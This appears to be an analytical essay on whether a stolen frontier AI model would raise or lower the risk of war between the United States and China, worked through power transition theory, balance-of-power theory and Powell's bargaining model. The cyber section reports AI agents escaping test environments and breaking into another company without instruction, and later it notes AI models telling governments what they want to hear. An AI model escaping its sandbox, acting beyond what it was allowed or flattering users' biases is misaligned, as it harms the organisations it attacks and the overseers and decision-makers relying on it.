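The arguments from diffusion all assume that people have to adopt AI themselves. But AI that could do the work of engineers, programmers and planners might do much of this work itself. It could redesign factories, write software and train staff, so adoption might take five years rather than the forty it took for electricity. AI would then look much more like a multiplier than a seventh component.

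But chips matter more in that world. If AI workers do most of the useful work, a state with nine times as many as its rival has a large advantage even if each worker is no better. More chips also speed up automated research. On Parrack's figures, an American lab would still do research nearly twice as fast as a Chinese rival that had stolen its model. The theft would most help a challenger that had plenty of chips but lacked a good model, which is roughly the opposite of China's position in 2026.

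Cyber operations are the most likely exception, because quality can matter more there than quantity. One copy of a model that finds a serious flaw in widely used software can open thousands of networks to attack. In April Lohn judged that a large boost from AI to China's hacking was still "more hypothetical than realized". The evidence then included a Chinese attacker who had linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, and used them with fairly ordinary tools against real victims. Events since then have made such a boost look much more plausible. Over the summer of 2026, as Parrack recounts, OpenAI's own agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A state that stole a model of that quality could deliberately order break-ins like these, which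 the agents carried out without instruction.

Parrack expects America's larger number of AIs to help here too, by putting several defenders against every Chinese attacker. Lohn's account of cyber defence suggests this is too optimistic. AI can already write patches faster than organisations can install them, and some systems are hard to shut down or restart, so extra defenders would spend much of their time waiting for humans. Attackers can also study each new patch to learn what it fixes, then target organisations that are slow to install it.

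A leak could therefore bring the challenger close to equality in cyber operations while leaving it well behind in the number of AI workers and hardly changing its steel, soldiers or ships. Such uneven strength is common. Before 1914, for example, Germany's economy rivalled Britain's but its navy was clearly weaker. Whether cyber parity affects aggregate power depends on what an attack could disable. An attacker that can only steal documents gains an advantage in one domain, but one that could stop its rival's ports, power stations and military communications for weeks would reduce the value of almost everything else the rival had. AI would then be a multiplier for the length of that war.

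## Power transition theory: why drawing level is dangerous

If a stolen model brought a challenger close to the leader in aggregate power, power transition theorists would expect the risk of war to rise. Organski explained why in *World Politics* (1958), and he and Kugler tested his reasons against about a century of great-power history in *The War Ledger* (1980).

### The theory's premises

Organski pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with one dominant nation at the top, the great powers just below it and weaker countries further down. The dominant nation builds an international order that suits itself and its friends, with rules and habits covering matters such as trade and borders. Organski put the United States at the top, with Britain as its predecessor and Russia or China as a possible successor. Kim and Gates noted in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (2015) that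 people were routinely comparing a rising China with the Germany of a century earlier.

In this theory, a state gets its power mainly from development at home. Organski and Kugler attribute differences in power to population, economic productivity and a government's ability to gather people and resources for national purposes. A large population is not enough without the other two. China had more people than any other country in 1950, but Tadeusz Kugler (not the co-author of *The War Ledger*) argues that its government's economic policies kept it from becoming a major global power for decades. He makes this point in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), a set of reviews of a book by Steve Chan, a critic of the theory.

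According to Organski and Kugler, balance-of-power theorists treat a state's own resources as more or less fixed, so a threatened state mostly looks for allies. If growth at home matters more, alliances protect the leading state less, because it would have to find new allies as fast as the challenger built factories, and keep them for decades.

A growing state is dangerous only if it is dissatisfied with the existing order, because a state that is satisfied with its share of the benefits has no reason to fight for a new order, however strong it becomes. The great powers that resent the order usually became strong after it was set up, when other states had already divided the benefits. The dominant nation and its supporters seldom give newcomers more than a small share.

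A dissatisfied state weighs what it gets now against what it could expect from a war. Suppose the existing order gives a challenger 20 per cent of whatever the two states are contesting, and that by fighting it would lose the equivalent of 15 per cent, whether it won or not. While the challenger is weak and has a 10 per cent chance of winning everything, it can expect 10 − 15 = −5 from a war, so it accepts its 20. Near parity, with a 50 per cent chance, it can expect 50 − 15 = 35, which is more than it gets in peace. The leader sees the challenger's demands growing and prepares to resist them, because it built the order and benefits most from it.

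The leader could presumably avoid the war by offering the challenger 35 or 40 per cent, and the theory doesn't explain well why the leader would refuse to do so. The political scientists Woosang Kim and James Morrow argue that if everyone can see a shift in power coming, the leader should grant concessions along the way, so that grievances never build up enough to cause a major war. Levy, another reviewer in the roundtable, calls this gap the lack of a theory of bargaining.

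Power transition theorists have also changed their minds about when they expect the war to start. Organski originally expected the challenger to attack before it overtook the leader, although he admitted that attacking while still weaker would be foolish. In 1980 he and Jacek Kugler concluded that the challenger attacked after overtaking. Levy points out that a 2000 book by Ronald Tammen and colleagues describes overtaking as creating the conditions for conflict, but a few pages later reports new research in which the probability of war rises before overtaking and falls afterwards.

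This disagreement matters after a leak because a copy alone can't put the challenger ahead in AI. A patient government would keep working on its own models and avoid a fight. Chan suggests that resentment, envy or desperation might lead a government to attack too early, which is plausible but hard to predict from a capability ratio. A leader that expects to lose its position might also attack first, though most power transition theorists have paid little attention to this.

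### Twenty cases and five wars

Organski and Kugler's central test covers 20 cases, each a pair of great powers, both strong enough to compete for the top position, over roughly twenty years. They compared the two countries' gross national products to see whether the weaker one reached parity and whether one overtook the other, then checked whether a major war followed.

| Balance between the two states | No major war | Major war | All cases |
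|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Parity without overtaking | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Parity with overtaking | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The top row looks bad for balance-of-power theory, which in its simple form predicts the most trouble when one state is far stronger. But wars were uncommon overall, so four peaceful cases are not surprising. If the five wars had fallen at random among the 20 cases, the chance that all four preponderance cases would be peaceful is

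15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17 ≈ 28 per cent.

The comparison between the two kinds of parity is more informative. Eleven of the 16 parity cases were peaceful. If overtaking made no difference, the chance of finding no war in the six cases without it would be

11/16 × 10/15 × 9/14 × 8/13 × 7/12 × 6/11 ≈ 6 per cent.

The table is better evidence for the danger of overtaking than for the danger of parity. In the six cases where states drew level and neither passed the other, they did not fight, as a balance-of-power theorist would expect. Combining the first two rows gives no wars in ten cases without overtaking, compared with five in ten cases with it. Chance alone would put all five wars in the overtaking row only 1.6 per cent of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the comparison is an obvious one to choose after seeing the results.

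All these percentages depend on the cases being independent, like coin tosses, and they clearly are not. The same few countries appear in many of the pairs, the same pair can appear in more than one period, and one war can produce several cases. Levy lists four wars in Organski and Kugler's analysis: the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and the two world wars. At least one of these must therefore account for more than one of the five war cases. For example, Germany declared war on Russia in August 1914 and Britain declared war on Germany three days later, so treating these as two cases would count one crisis twice.

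How much this weakens the result is hard to say. Suppose the 16 parity cases contain only as much information as eight independent ones would, with no wars in three cases without overtaking and three wars in five cases with it. The 6 per cent then becomes 18 per cent. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates of national output, which are rough for the nineteenth century. If better figures moved one of the five wars into the row without overtaking, that row would have one war in seven cases and the other would have four in nine. If the wars were distributed at random among the 16 cases, the smaller row would have at most one war about 23 per cent of the time.

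Some of the wars fit the theory badly. Levy agrees with Chan that no state in the Franco-Prussian or Russo-Japanese war was trying to challenge Britain or the global order. He also agrees that Germany mainly wanted to dominate continental Europe in both world wars, and that in 1914 it worried most about a rising Russia. Germany's overtaking Britain economically may therefore not have caused the two countries to fight. To explain how the world wars began, Levy would start with balance-of-power theory.

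Organski and Kugler's choice of cases raises another problem. They argued that a power transition was a necessary condition for war between the leading great powers, and all five wars in the table meet that condition. But Chan identifies numerous great-power wars that took place without a transition. *The Distribution of Power and the Onset of War* (Siverson and Sullivan, 1983) found that the evidence linking equal power to war owed much to how the studies were designed, including which cases they left out. *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Houweling and Siccama, 1988) raised very serious objections to Organski and Kugler's test procedure.

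Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory and also contributed to the roundtable, thinks much of this criticism misses the point. He takes the core claim to be only that parity makes war more probable, and thinks the questions of who attacks and when can wait for better evidence. He believes that later studies consistently support the core claim. The claim has to rest mostly on those studies, because a table of five wars is too small to be the main evidence.

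### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison's book *Destined for War* (2017) popularized a simpler version of the argument. Allison calls the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. He looked at 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war.

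That is a rate of 75 per cent, but it is weaker evidence than Organski and Kugler's 50 per cent because all 16 of Allison's cases involve a rising power that threatened a ruling one. Without a comparison group of cases in which the balance of power was stable, there is no way to tell how many of the 12 wars would have happened anyway. Great powers often fought one another in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, regardless of which one was rising.

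Jonathan DiCicco, who wrote the introduction to the roundtable, calls Allison's argument "a sort of folk wisdom" with loose historical support and considers power transition theory more sophisticated. Levy criticizes Allison for presenting the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany and adding only a few pages on Germany and Russia at the end of the chapter. The political scientist William Thompson, whom Levy cites, objects that Allison mixes contests over a single region with contests over the whole global system, although the two may have quite different chances of ending in war.

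The peaceful rise of the United States is also hard to explain with Allison's theory. The American economy passed Britain's between 1875 and 1880, according to Tammen and colleagues, and the two countries never fought over it. Levy thinks this counts against Allison but not Organski, because the United States was arguably content with the order Britain had built and only wanted a larger share of its benefits. Tammen and colleagues add that the two countries had similar institutions and that British investors were making good money in America.

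### Measuring dissatisfaction

This defence of the theory works only if researchers can measure dissatisfaction without first checking whether there was a war. Otherwise they could explain any peaceful transition by saying that the challenger must have been satisfied. Someone writing in 1896 could have made a decent case that the United States was dissatisfied. It had come close to war with Britain in 1861, after an American warship stopped a British mail steamer and seized two Confederate envoys, and the two countries had quarrelled over Venezuela's border in 1895.

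In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner proposed measuring a challenger's dissatisfaction in advance by comparing its extraordinary military build-ups with the dominant power's. Parity gives a challenger the opportunity to fight. Lemke and Werner take an extraordinary build-up larger than the dominant power's as a sign that the challenger is also willing to fight for change. They found strong evidence that war is much more likely when both conditions hold, among major powers and in some local hierarchies of minor powers.

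An advantage of using a military build-up to measure willingness is that researchers can observe it before a war. But governments also build up their forces out of fear. A challenger that is content with the existing order but expects the leader to attack might buy the same tanks as one that wants to overturn it. The build-up also makes the challenger stronger, so the measure of willingness is not completely separate from the measure of opportunity.

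Other researchers have compared states' alliances, assuming that a satisfied state will have roughly the same allies as the leader. China looks dissatisfied by this measure, since its only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, while the United States has dozens of treaty allies. But China had the same treaty in the 1980s, when Washington was selling it military equipment. The measure has hardly changed since then, so it captures little of how relations between the two countries have changed.

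Another proposed measure of dissatisfaction is the cost of borrowing, since a state that benefits from the existing order should find it easier to borrow. In 2025 the Chinese government could borrow for ten years at under 2 per cent, while the American government paid over 4 per cent. By this measure, the United States would be the dissatisfied state, but low Chinese inflation and limits on moving money abroad explain the gap much better. Levy reports that every attempt to measure dissatisfaction has met substantial objections, although he thinks a 2018 approach by Susan Sample is more promising.

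Military spending is also ambiguous. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is fast for most countries but slower than the budget grew in most years before 2016. Its nuclear forces look more like an extraordinary build-up. The US Defense Department's estimate of China's stockpile rose from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Whether China counts as dissatisfied on Lemke and Werner's measure may therefore depend on whether researchers use its defence budget or its warhead stockpile.

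The experts in the roundtable also disagree about whether China wants to change the existing order. Chan considers the evidence inconclusive and thinks the United States has been the more disruptive of the two. Tadeusz Kugler replies with a list of hostile or expensive Chinese behaviour, including fistfights with Indian troops on a disputed border, land and sea grabs in the South China Sea, permanent overseas bases and the world's second-largest navy. Levy takes no side on China, but he accepts Chan's point that researchers should check whether the dominant power is satisfied instead of assuming it is.

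Part of the trouble is that people use "dissatisfied" and "revisionist" interchangeably. Levy distinguishes a state's dislike of the existing order from a policy of changing it, because a dissatisfied state may be too weak to act or may prefer a less risky strategy. Zhang cites a definition of revisionism as dissatisfaction that a state has acted on in ways that involve war or are prone to cause it. Using revisionism in that sense to predict war partly assumes the answer. *L'ascesa di Pechino e il revisionismo* (Termine, 2021) applies the existing concepts of revisionism to Chinese foreign policy and finds persistent flaws in them.

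It also matters whether China dislikes the regional order or the global one. A government might accept the global trading system, which has made it rich, and still resent American forces near its coast. *Regional and Global Revisionism* (Pisciotta, 2023) uses four variables, including a state's power, to sort the threats that Russia and China pose. Levy thinks researchers have neglected how the rise of a regional power affects its relationship with a global one, and China may be such a case.

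### Is theft growth, a build-up or neither?

Stealing an AI model is not growth in Organski and Kugler's sense, because it does not immediately make a country more productive or its government better at mobilising resources. Both could happen later if the model spreads through the economy. The theory is about growth that both sides expect to continue, which gives the challenger reason to believe it can reach the top. But a challenger with one stolen model will be as far behind as before within months, unless it steals again or learns to build better models itself.

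One of Organski and Kugler's other findings gives some indirect support for treating a single theft as minor. They found that countries defeated in major wars made up their losses in less than two decades, ending up about where they would have been if the war had never happened. They called this the "phoenix factor". If a defeat that large doesn't change a country's long-run path, a one-off gain from espionage may not either. (The comparison is loose, because a stolen model might speed up the thief's research and so change the path.)

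Theft isn't the kind of build-up Lemke and Werner had in mind either. An extraordinary build-up is a useful sign of intent because a government has to raise taxes or cut other spending for years to fund it, usually in full view of its rivals. Stealing a model is cheap by comparison, so a state that is content with the existing order might do it too. In the 1980s Israel ran a spy, Jonathan Pollard, inside American naval intelligence, though it had no wish to overturn the American-led order.

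The challenger's actions after the theft could count as a build-up. If it doubled its spending on military AI, bought large numbers of drones to go with the model and retrained its officers to use them, Lemke and Werner's argument would apply to all of that, just as it would if the challenger had developed the model itself.

The leader's response to a theft could still increase the challenger's dissatisfaction. If the leader cut the challenger off from chips and markets, the challenger would get less out of the existing order and have more reason to want a different one. The leader might also mistake ordinary espionage for preparation for war. Chan worries more broadly that leaders who believe power transitions cause wars will treat their rivals as enemies and so help start one.

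### Which row does a copy belong in?

If AI were the only measure of power, a challenger that stole a perfect copy of the leading state's AI would belong in the middle row of Organski and Kugler's table, which covers challengers that reach parity without overtaking. None of the six cases in that row ended in war. But Organski and Kugler sorted their cases by national output, so the right row for a theft depends on what else the two states have.

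If AI multiplies all other sources of power, a challenger that is well behind in everything else stays short of parity even with a perfect copy of the leader's AI. But a challenger with 140 per cent of the leader's other strengths, which was China's level in 2007 as measured by CINC, overtakes the leader in aggregate power just by matching its AI, and so belongs in the row where half the cases ended in war.

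If AI adds only a little to national power, the stolen copy may not move the two countries to a different row. On GDP adjusted for prices, for example, China passed the United States in the mid-2010s, so the pair was already in the bottom row before anyone worried about stolen models. The two countries have not gone to war, although a twenty-year period starting in the mid-2010s is not over yet.

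Nobody can be sure on the day of a theft which row of the table applies, because a challenger that has just drawn level may later fall back, stay level or move ahead. If the table's rates applied, the chance of war after reaching parity would be half the chance that the challenger goes on to overtake. A 10 per cent chance of overtaking would mean a 5 per cent risk of war over the period, and an 80 per cent chance would mean a 40 per cent risk. These figures are not forecasts for the United States and China, partly because all five wars in the table began before any state had nuclear weapons.

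The six peaceful cases in the middle row are also less reassuring than they look. Even if each case had a 39 per cent chance of war, six independent cases would all be peaceful about 5 per cent of the time. And national output doesn't jump in a week, so none of those six pairs drew level as suddenly as a thief could.

The type of theft probably matters more than whether one has happened. If Organski and Kugler are right that overtaking is what leads to war, the leader should worry more about a rival that steals its methods and learns to build better models than about one that keeps copying its latest model.

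## Balance-of-power theory: why equality should deter

Balance-of-power theorists would expect the same theft to make war less likely. Most of their argument comes from two books, Hans Morgenthau's *Politics Among Nations* (1948) and Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979).

### From no world government to a balance

The argument starts from the fact that no authority stands above states. An invaded country has no police to call and can only ask other countries for help, which they may refuse. In a 1988 essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz credits Morgenthau with recognising that people who compete for scarce goods without an arbiter will struggle for power even if none of them is evil. So the argument doesn't require either the leader or the challenger to be unusually aggressive.

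In balance-of-power theory, a state that can win easily may attack. Suppose two states each hold half of a contested territory. If one has a 90 per cent chance of winning all of it, and expects war losses equivalent to 5 per cent of the territory, it can expect 90 − 5 = 85 from fighting, far more than the 50 it has. Against an equal, its chance of winning falls to 50 per cent and its losses in a harder war might rise to 20, so it can expect only 30 and has reason not to attack. This result depends on the territory being evenly split. A dominant state that already held 90 per cent would have no reason to attack in either case, which is why power transition theorists can expect it to keep the peace.

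States that fear a stronger state try to catch up with it. Waltz divided their options into internal efforts, such as building up the economy and the armed forces, and external ones, mainly alliances. He also expected rivals to copy whatever worked. After Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other major continental powers and Japan imitated its general staff, the body of officers who planned its wars.

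### Forming a balance and keeping the peace

The claim that states tend to form balances is different from the claim that balances prevent war. Waltz's theory is mainly about how balances form. He expected states to restore a balance after something upset it, but did not claim to predict particular wars.

Balance-of-power theory claims that balances form and that equality between powers deters war, but the same episode can support one claim and undermine the other. By 1907 Britain, France and Russia had drawn together against Germany and Austria-Hungary, which is good evidence that balances form, but seven years later they were all at war. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was far stronger than any other country, yet for many years no coalition formed against it and no great powers fought each other. The Cold War fits both claims better, but the superpowers also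 had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say how much equality contributed to the peace between them.

Balancing can mean going to war. The coalition that defeated Napoleon in 1814 restored the balance by invading France. Great powers have also preserved the balance among themselves at a weaker country's expense, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did when each took a piece of Poland in 1772.

States have often copied each other's weapons. This is a reason to expect challengers to steal good AI models, but it is not evidence that equally good models would prevent a war.

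### Theft as imitation

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. Soviet engineers took one apart and copied it. In August 1947 three of the copies flew over an air show near Moscow, where Western observers could have mistaken them for the three American originals. The appearance of a fourth aircraft, a transport based on the same design, meant that Soviet factories were building their own bombers.

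Stealing an AI model is the same kind of balancing, but much quicker. Unlike an alliance, it also doesn't rely on a partner that could desert in a crisis, though the stolen model goes out of date within months.

If the stolen copy brought the two states close to equality, the leader would be much less tempted to coerce its rival. A state that alone had the best AI for cyberattacks could threaten to shut down its rival's ports with little fear of retaliation in kind. Once the rival had the same model, carrying out the threat would be riskier and less likely to work.

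The challenger would have less reason to fear that the leader could disarm it. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They add that such fears, even if unjustified, could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. The challenger could use its copy of the leader's model to search its own networks for weaknesses and judge how much it had to fear.

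These predictions hold only if the first strike doesn't decide the war. Suppose two equal states evenly share territory worth 100, whichever attacks first has an 80 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each loses 20 by fighting. Striking first is then worth 80 − 20 = 60, compared with 50 for peace and 20 − 20 = 0 for being attacked first. Both states have a reason to attack, and each knows the other does too. A leaked model that was much better at breaking into military networks than at securing them could create this situation, because either state could then disarm the other, when before the theft only one could.

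### Do equals know that they are equal?

The argument also assumes that two equal states know they are equal, which is probably its weakest premise. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength, and end when fighting has settled the disagreement. If so, a clear imbalance is safer than equality, because both sides can see who would win.

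Suppose two equally strong states evenly share a territory worth 100, but each puts its own chance of winning a war for all of it at 65 per cent. If each expects losses of 10 from the fighting, it expects to end up with 65 − 10 = 55. That is more than the 50 it has, so both prefer war. If they knew that their chances were really 50 per cent, each would expect only 40 and stay at peace. They would also stay at peace if they expected losses of 20, because even at 65 per cent each would expect only 45. States that expect greater losses must therefore be more overconfident before they prefer war.

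The political scientist William Reed argued in *Information, Power, and War* (2003) that uncertainty is greatest near parity. To see how this can happen, suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. The state knows its own strength is 100, but its estimate of its rival's strength could be 25 per cent too high or too low.

| Rival's true strength | Range of estimates | Estimated chance of beating the rival | Spread in percentage points |
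|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 to 12.5 | 89% to 93% | 4 |
| 20 | 15 to 25 | 80% to 87% | 7 |
| 50 | 37.5 to 62.5 | 62% to 73% | 11 |
| 100 | 75 to 125 | 44% to 57% | 13 |

The same percentage error matters about three times as much against an equal as against a rival with a tenth of the state's strength. Most of that increase comes well before parity, so crossing the 80 per cent line makes little difference. If AI multiplies everything else, the theft in the earlier 60:40 example would raise the challenger from 17 to 67 per cent of the leader's power and roughly double the spread, from 6 points to 12.

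In this model, two equal states would each have to underestimate the other's strength by nearly half to believe they had a 65 per cent chance of winning. But real wars may magnify small advantages. If the odds of winning rise with the cube of relative strength, underestimating the rival by 19 per cent is enough.

A balance-of-power theorist could reply that uncertainty itself deters war. A government that puts its chances at 50 per cent has no idea who would win, which is a good reason for caution. Blainey worried about governments that are each too confident of winning. Near parity, governments have more room to be overconfident, but also to be too pessimistic, and two equal states that each put their chances at 35 per cent would be very unlikely to fight.

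It is hard to tell which mistake is more common. Blainey pointed out that in 1914 many leaders on both sides expected a short, victorious war. But historians look harder for overconfidence before wars than before crises that ended peacefully. To judge how dangerous overconfidence is, we would also need to know how often overconfident governments stayed at peace.

Morgenthau argued that because governments can't measure power exactly, each seeks superiority rather than equality, to leave a margin of safety in case it has miscalculated. Two rivals can't both achieve this. If the state leading in AI discovered that a rival had stolen its capability, it would probably try to regain its lead, so even if equality does deter, it might not last long.

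### When only the thief knows

A stolen copy can't deter a leader that doesn't know about it. Suppose both states agree before the theft that the leader would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. The challenger then secretly steals a model that cuts the leader's true chance to 60 per cent. The challenger now puts its own chance at 40 per cent, while the leader still puts its own at 80. The two figures add up to 120 per cent, so the theft has created a disagreement. The leader may go on making demands that suited its old position, and the challenger may refuse them.

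The challenger could correct the mistake by revealing what it has. But that would probably end its access to the leader's systems and invite retaliation, so it has good reason to stay quiet.

If the leader discovers the theft, both sides could be better informed than they were before it. The challenger can test the leader's best model directly, and the leader knows that the challenger's best model is at least as capable as the stolen one. This is close to the kind of equality that should deter war, at least in model quality.

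### Why AI is hard to count

Waltz thought that states were less likely to misjudge a rival's own strength than the strength and reliability of a coalition. This implies that two self-reliant powers are less likely to miscalculate than opposing coalitions, but the argument was more plausible when strength meant tanks and aircraft. The Soviet copying of the American B-29 bomber became apparent in 1947 when a fourth aircraft of that design flew over Moscow, because the Soviets had only three flyable originals. A stolen AI model need not produce any such sign.

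The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 essay collection by Kreps, Miles Brundage and others. Outsiders can't easily see progress in AI because it happens largely in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which model it is running. Commercial developers also do much of the most advanced work and may not act as their governments intend.

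Tests of AI models offer limited help. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI's capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. They also note that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. It might count its own forces correctly but overestimate what they could do.

### Would faster development bring clarity?

Kreps thinks this uncertainty is a reason to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) faster. Kreps defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. In Kreps's view, the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend, and faster development would shorten that period. The precedent is the early nuclear age, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises, including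 those over Berlin and Cuba.

The argument assumes moderate transparency. Governments and rival companies would need to see information such as test results and the scale of training, but not the models' inner workings. Kreps suggests that tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use could provide some of this information without intrusive inspections.

Transparency seems to matter most here. Suppose each government's knowledge of its rival's best model is always six months out of date. If the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year, the estimate is 7 points too low, and if progress doubles to 28 points a year, it is 14 points too low. A murky period that covers 84 points of progress would last six years at the slower pace and three at the faster one, so doubling the pace halves the period but doubles the error throughout it. That would probably be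 worse overall, because governments may be able to tolerate many small errors but not one large one.

Brundage argues that speed is dangerous because fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Kreps allowed 15 to 30 years for full AGI, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable. Yet Rendall and colleagues found AI's capabilities hard to assess in 2026, which suggests that fast progress alone has not made them much easier to assess.

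Kreps concedes that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. A theft would make this worse by giving the victim new reasons to hide its research and computing clusters. The rival would then learn less about what the victim built next.

Kreps also hopes that AGI could reduce misunderstanding by forecasting how each side would react in a crisis, and thinks it would help if rivals' forecasts converged. Kreps has voluntary cooperation in mind, but a theft would also give both governments the same model. They might still get different answers, because each would give it different secrets about its own forces. Brundage also notes that AI systems readily give answers that fit people's biases. Two equally powerful governments that wanted good news could ask the same model about their chances and each get a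 65 per cent estimate of winning.

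## Why the match between power and benefits may matter more

When a state grows stronger, it can demand more from its rival, and the rival has more reason to give in to any particular demand. Balance-of-power theorists worry about the larger demands, while power transition theorists emphasise the rival's greater willingness to give in, so they expect a preponderant state to get its way without a fight. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, pointed out that both effects occur together and built a mathematical model to see which is stronger.

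In the model, the risk of war depends on how closely each state's share of the benefits matches its share of the power, so neither school is right. Two equally powerful states can be close to war if one has most of the benefits, while a weak state and a strong one can live in peace if the weak state's share of the benefits is correspondingly small.

### Powell's model

Two states share something worth 1 in total, such as a territory or, more loosely, everything the international order gives them. They take turns proposing a new division. The other state can accept the proposal, reject it and make a counter-offer, or attack. Until they agree or fight, both keep their present shares. The winner of a war takes everything, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting.

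The argument uses three quantities:

- *p* is the challenger's chance of winning a war.
- *q* is the challenger's present share.
- *c* is the cost of war to each state, on the same scale as the good itself.

The challenger expects *p* − *c* from fighting, so it prefers war to the status quo when *p* − *c* is greater than *q*. The leader expects 1 − *p* − *c* from fighting and already has 1 − *q*, so it prefers war when *q* − *p* is greater than *c*. Powell calls a state in either position dissatisfied. His use of the word is narrower than Organski's, because it depends only on whether a state expects to gain by fighting. The two states can't both be dissatisfied, since *p* would have to be both above and below *q*.

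Now suppose that the challenger's chance of winning, *p*, equals its share of the benefits, *q*. If both are 0.10, the challenger can expect 0.10 − *c* from a war and already has 0.10, while the leader can expect 0.90 − *c* and already has 0.90. Each side would therefore expect to lose *c* by fighting. The same is true if *p* and *q* are both 0.50, so equal power gives neither side any further reason to avoid war. But if the challenger has an even chance of winning and only 0.10 of the benefits, it expects to gain from war whenever *c* is below 0.40.

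### The same leak with two different outcomes

Suppose a leak raises the challenger's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.45, and war would impose a loss of 0.10 on each side. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's combined power, the challenger has gone from 43 per cent of the leader's power to 82 per cent, just above the conventional threshold for parity. Anyone who looked only at the capability ratio would make the same prediction whatever the challenger's share of the benefits, and the table shows why that would be a mistake.

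| Challenger's share | Time | Challenger expects from war | Leader has | Leader expects from war | Who prefers war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Before the leak | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Neither |
| 0.30 | After the leak | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.45 | Challenger |
| 0.45 | Before the leak | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Leader |
| 0.45 | After the leak | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Neither |

Before the leak, a challenger with 0.30 of the benefits had as much as its strength could get it. After the leak, it could expect to gain 0.05 by fighting. A challenger with 0.45 had more than it could defend before the leak, perhaps because it won its share when it was stronger. The leader had a reason to take some of that share back, and the leak removed that reason.

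How much the theft shifts power also matters. In the earlier example of two states that split everything except AI 60:40, the theft raises the challenger's share of combined power from 0.37 to 0.41 if AI is one of seven components. If power and benefits matched beforehand, the resulting gap of 0.04 is too small to justify a war that costs 0.10. If AI instead multiplies everything else, the challenger's share rises from 0.14 to 0.40, and the gap of 0.26 is large enough.

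### Why a dissatisfied challenger might not get a deal

A challenger that prefers war to the status quo would usually prefer a better deal to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks what prevents leaders from reaching a settlement that would avoid the costs of fighting. After the leak, the challenger should accept any share above *p* − *c*, or 0.35, and the leader should accept any division that leaves the challenger less than *p* + *c*, or 0.55. Both sides would do better with any share between those figures than with war. Before the leak, the range ran from 0.20 to 0.40. The range is always 2*c* wide, so the leak moves it without shrinking it.

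If the leader knew the challenger's cost of fighting, it would raise the challenger's share from 0.30 to 0.35 and there would be no war. But in Powell's model each state knows only its own cost. Suppose the leader's cost is 0.10, and when it makes its offer it thinks the challenger's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.20, with every value equally likely.

| Share offered to the challenger | Chance that the challenger attacks | Leader's expected result |
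|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no concession) | 75% | 0.513 |
| 0.35 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.40 | 25% | 0.563 |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0.550 |

The leader does best by offering 0.40 and accepting a one in four chance of war. Offering another 0.05 would guarantee peace, but most challengers would have accepted 0.40 anyway. A challenger whose cost of war is 0.10 takes the offer, while one whose cost is below 0.05 attacks. The low-cost challenger can't easily avoid war by telling the leader its cost is low, because a challenger with a high cost would say the same thing.

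Powell works out the risk for wars that could be much more expensive, with each side's cost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of war is then

|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

until the gap between power and benefits reaches 0.5, after which it stays at 25 per cent. For a gap of 0.15 it is 12.75 per cent. The leak therefore raises the risk from zero to 12.75 per cent if the challenger has 0.30 of the benefits, and lowers it from 12.75 per cent to zero if the challenger has 0.45.

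The 12.75 per cent figure depends on the assumed costs, but the result that war is least likely when power matches benefits holds for any beliefs about costs, as long as neither state enjoys risk for its own sake. Werner (1999), in *Choosing Demands Strategically*, reports that in a separate model, a perceived gap between power and benefits is also a permissive condition for conflict, making it possible but not certain.

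The model leaves out some of what makes a leak dangerous. In the model, both states know *p*, so it can't represent a theft that only the thief knows about. Power also stays fixed while they bargain, which rules out wars fought for fear of a future shift in power. Powell (2006) later argued that private information often explains long wars poorly. That seems right, because after two years of fighting each side should have a fair idea of what the other will tolerate.

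### Does the status quo survive a refusal?

Using a similar model, Fearon had earlier found instead that the balance of power had no effect on the chance of war. Lake and Wan make the same claim in a 2025 essay for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict. They argue that the likely winner of a war should get a better settlement, but that both sides still gain by settling.

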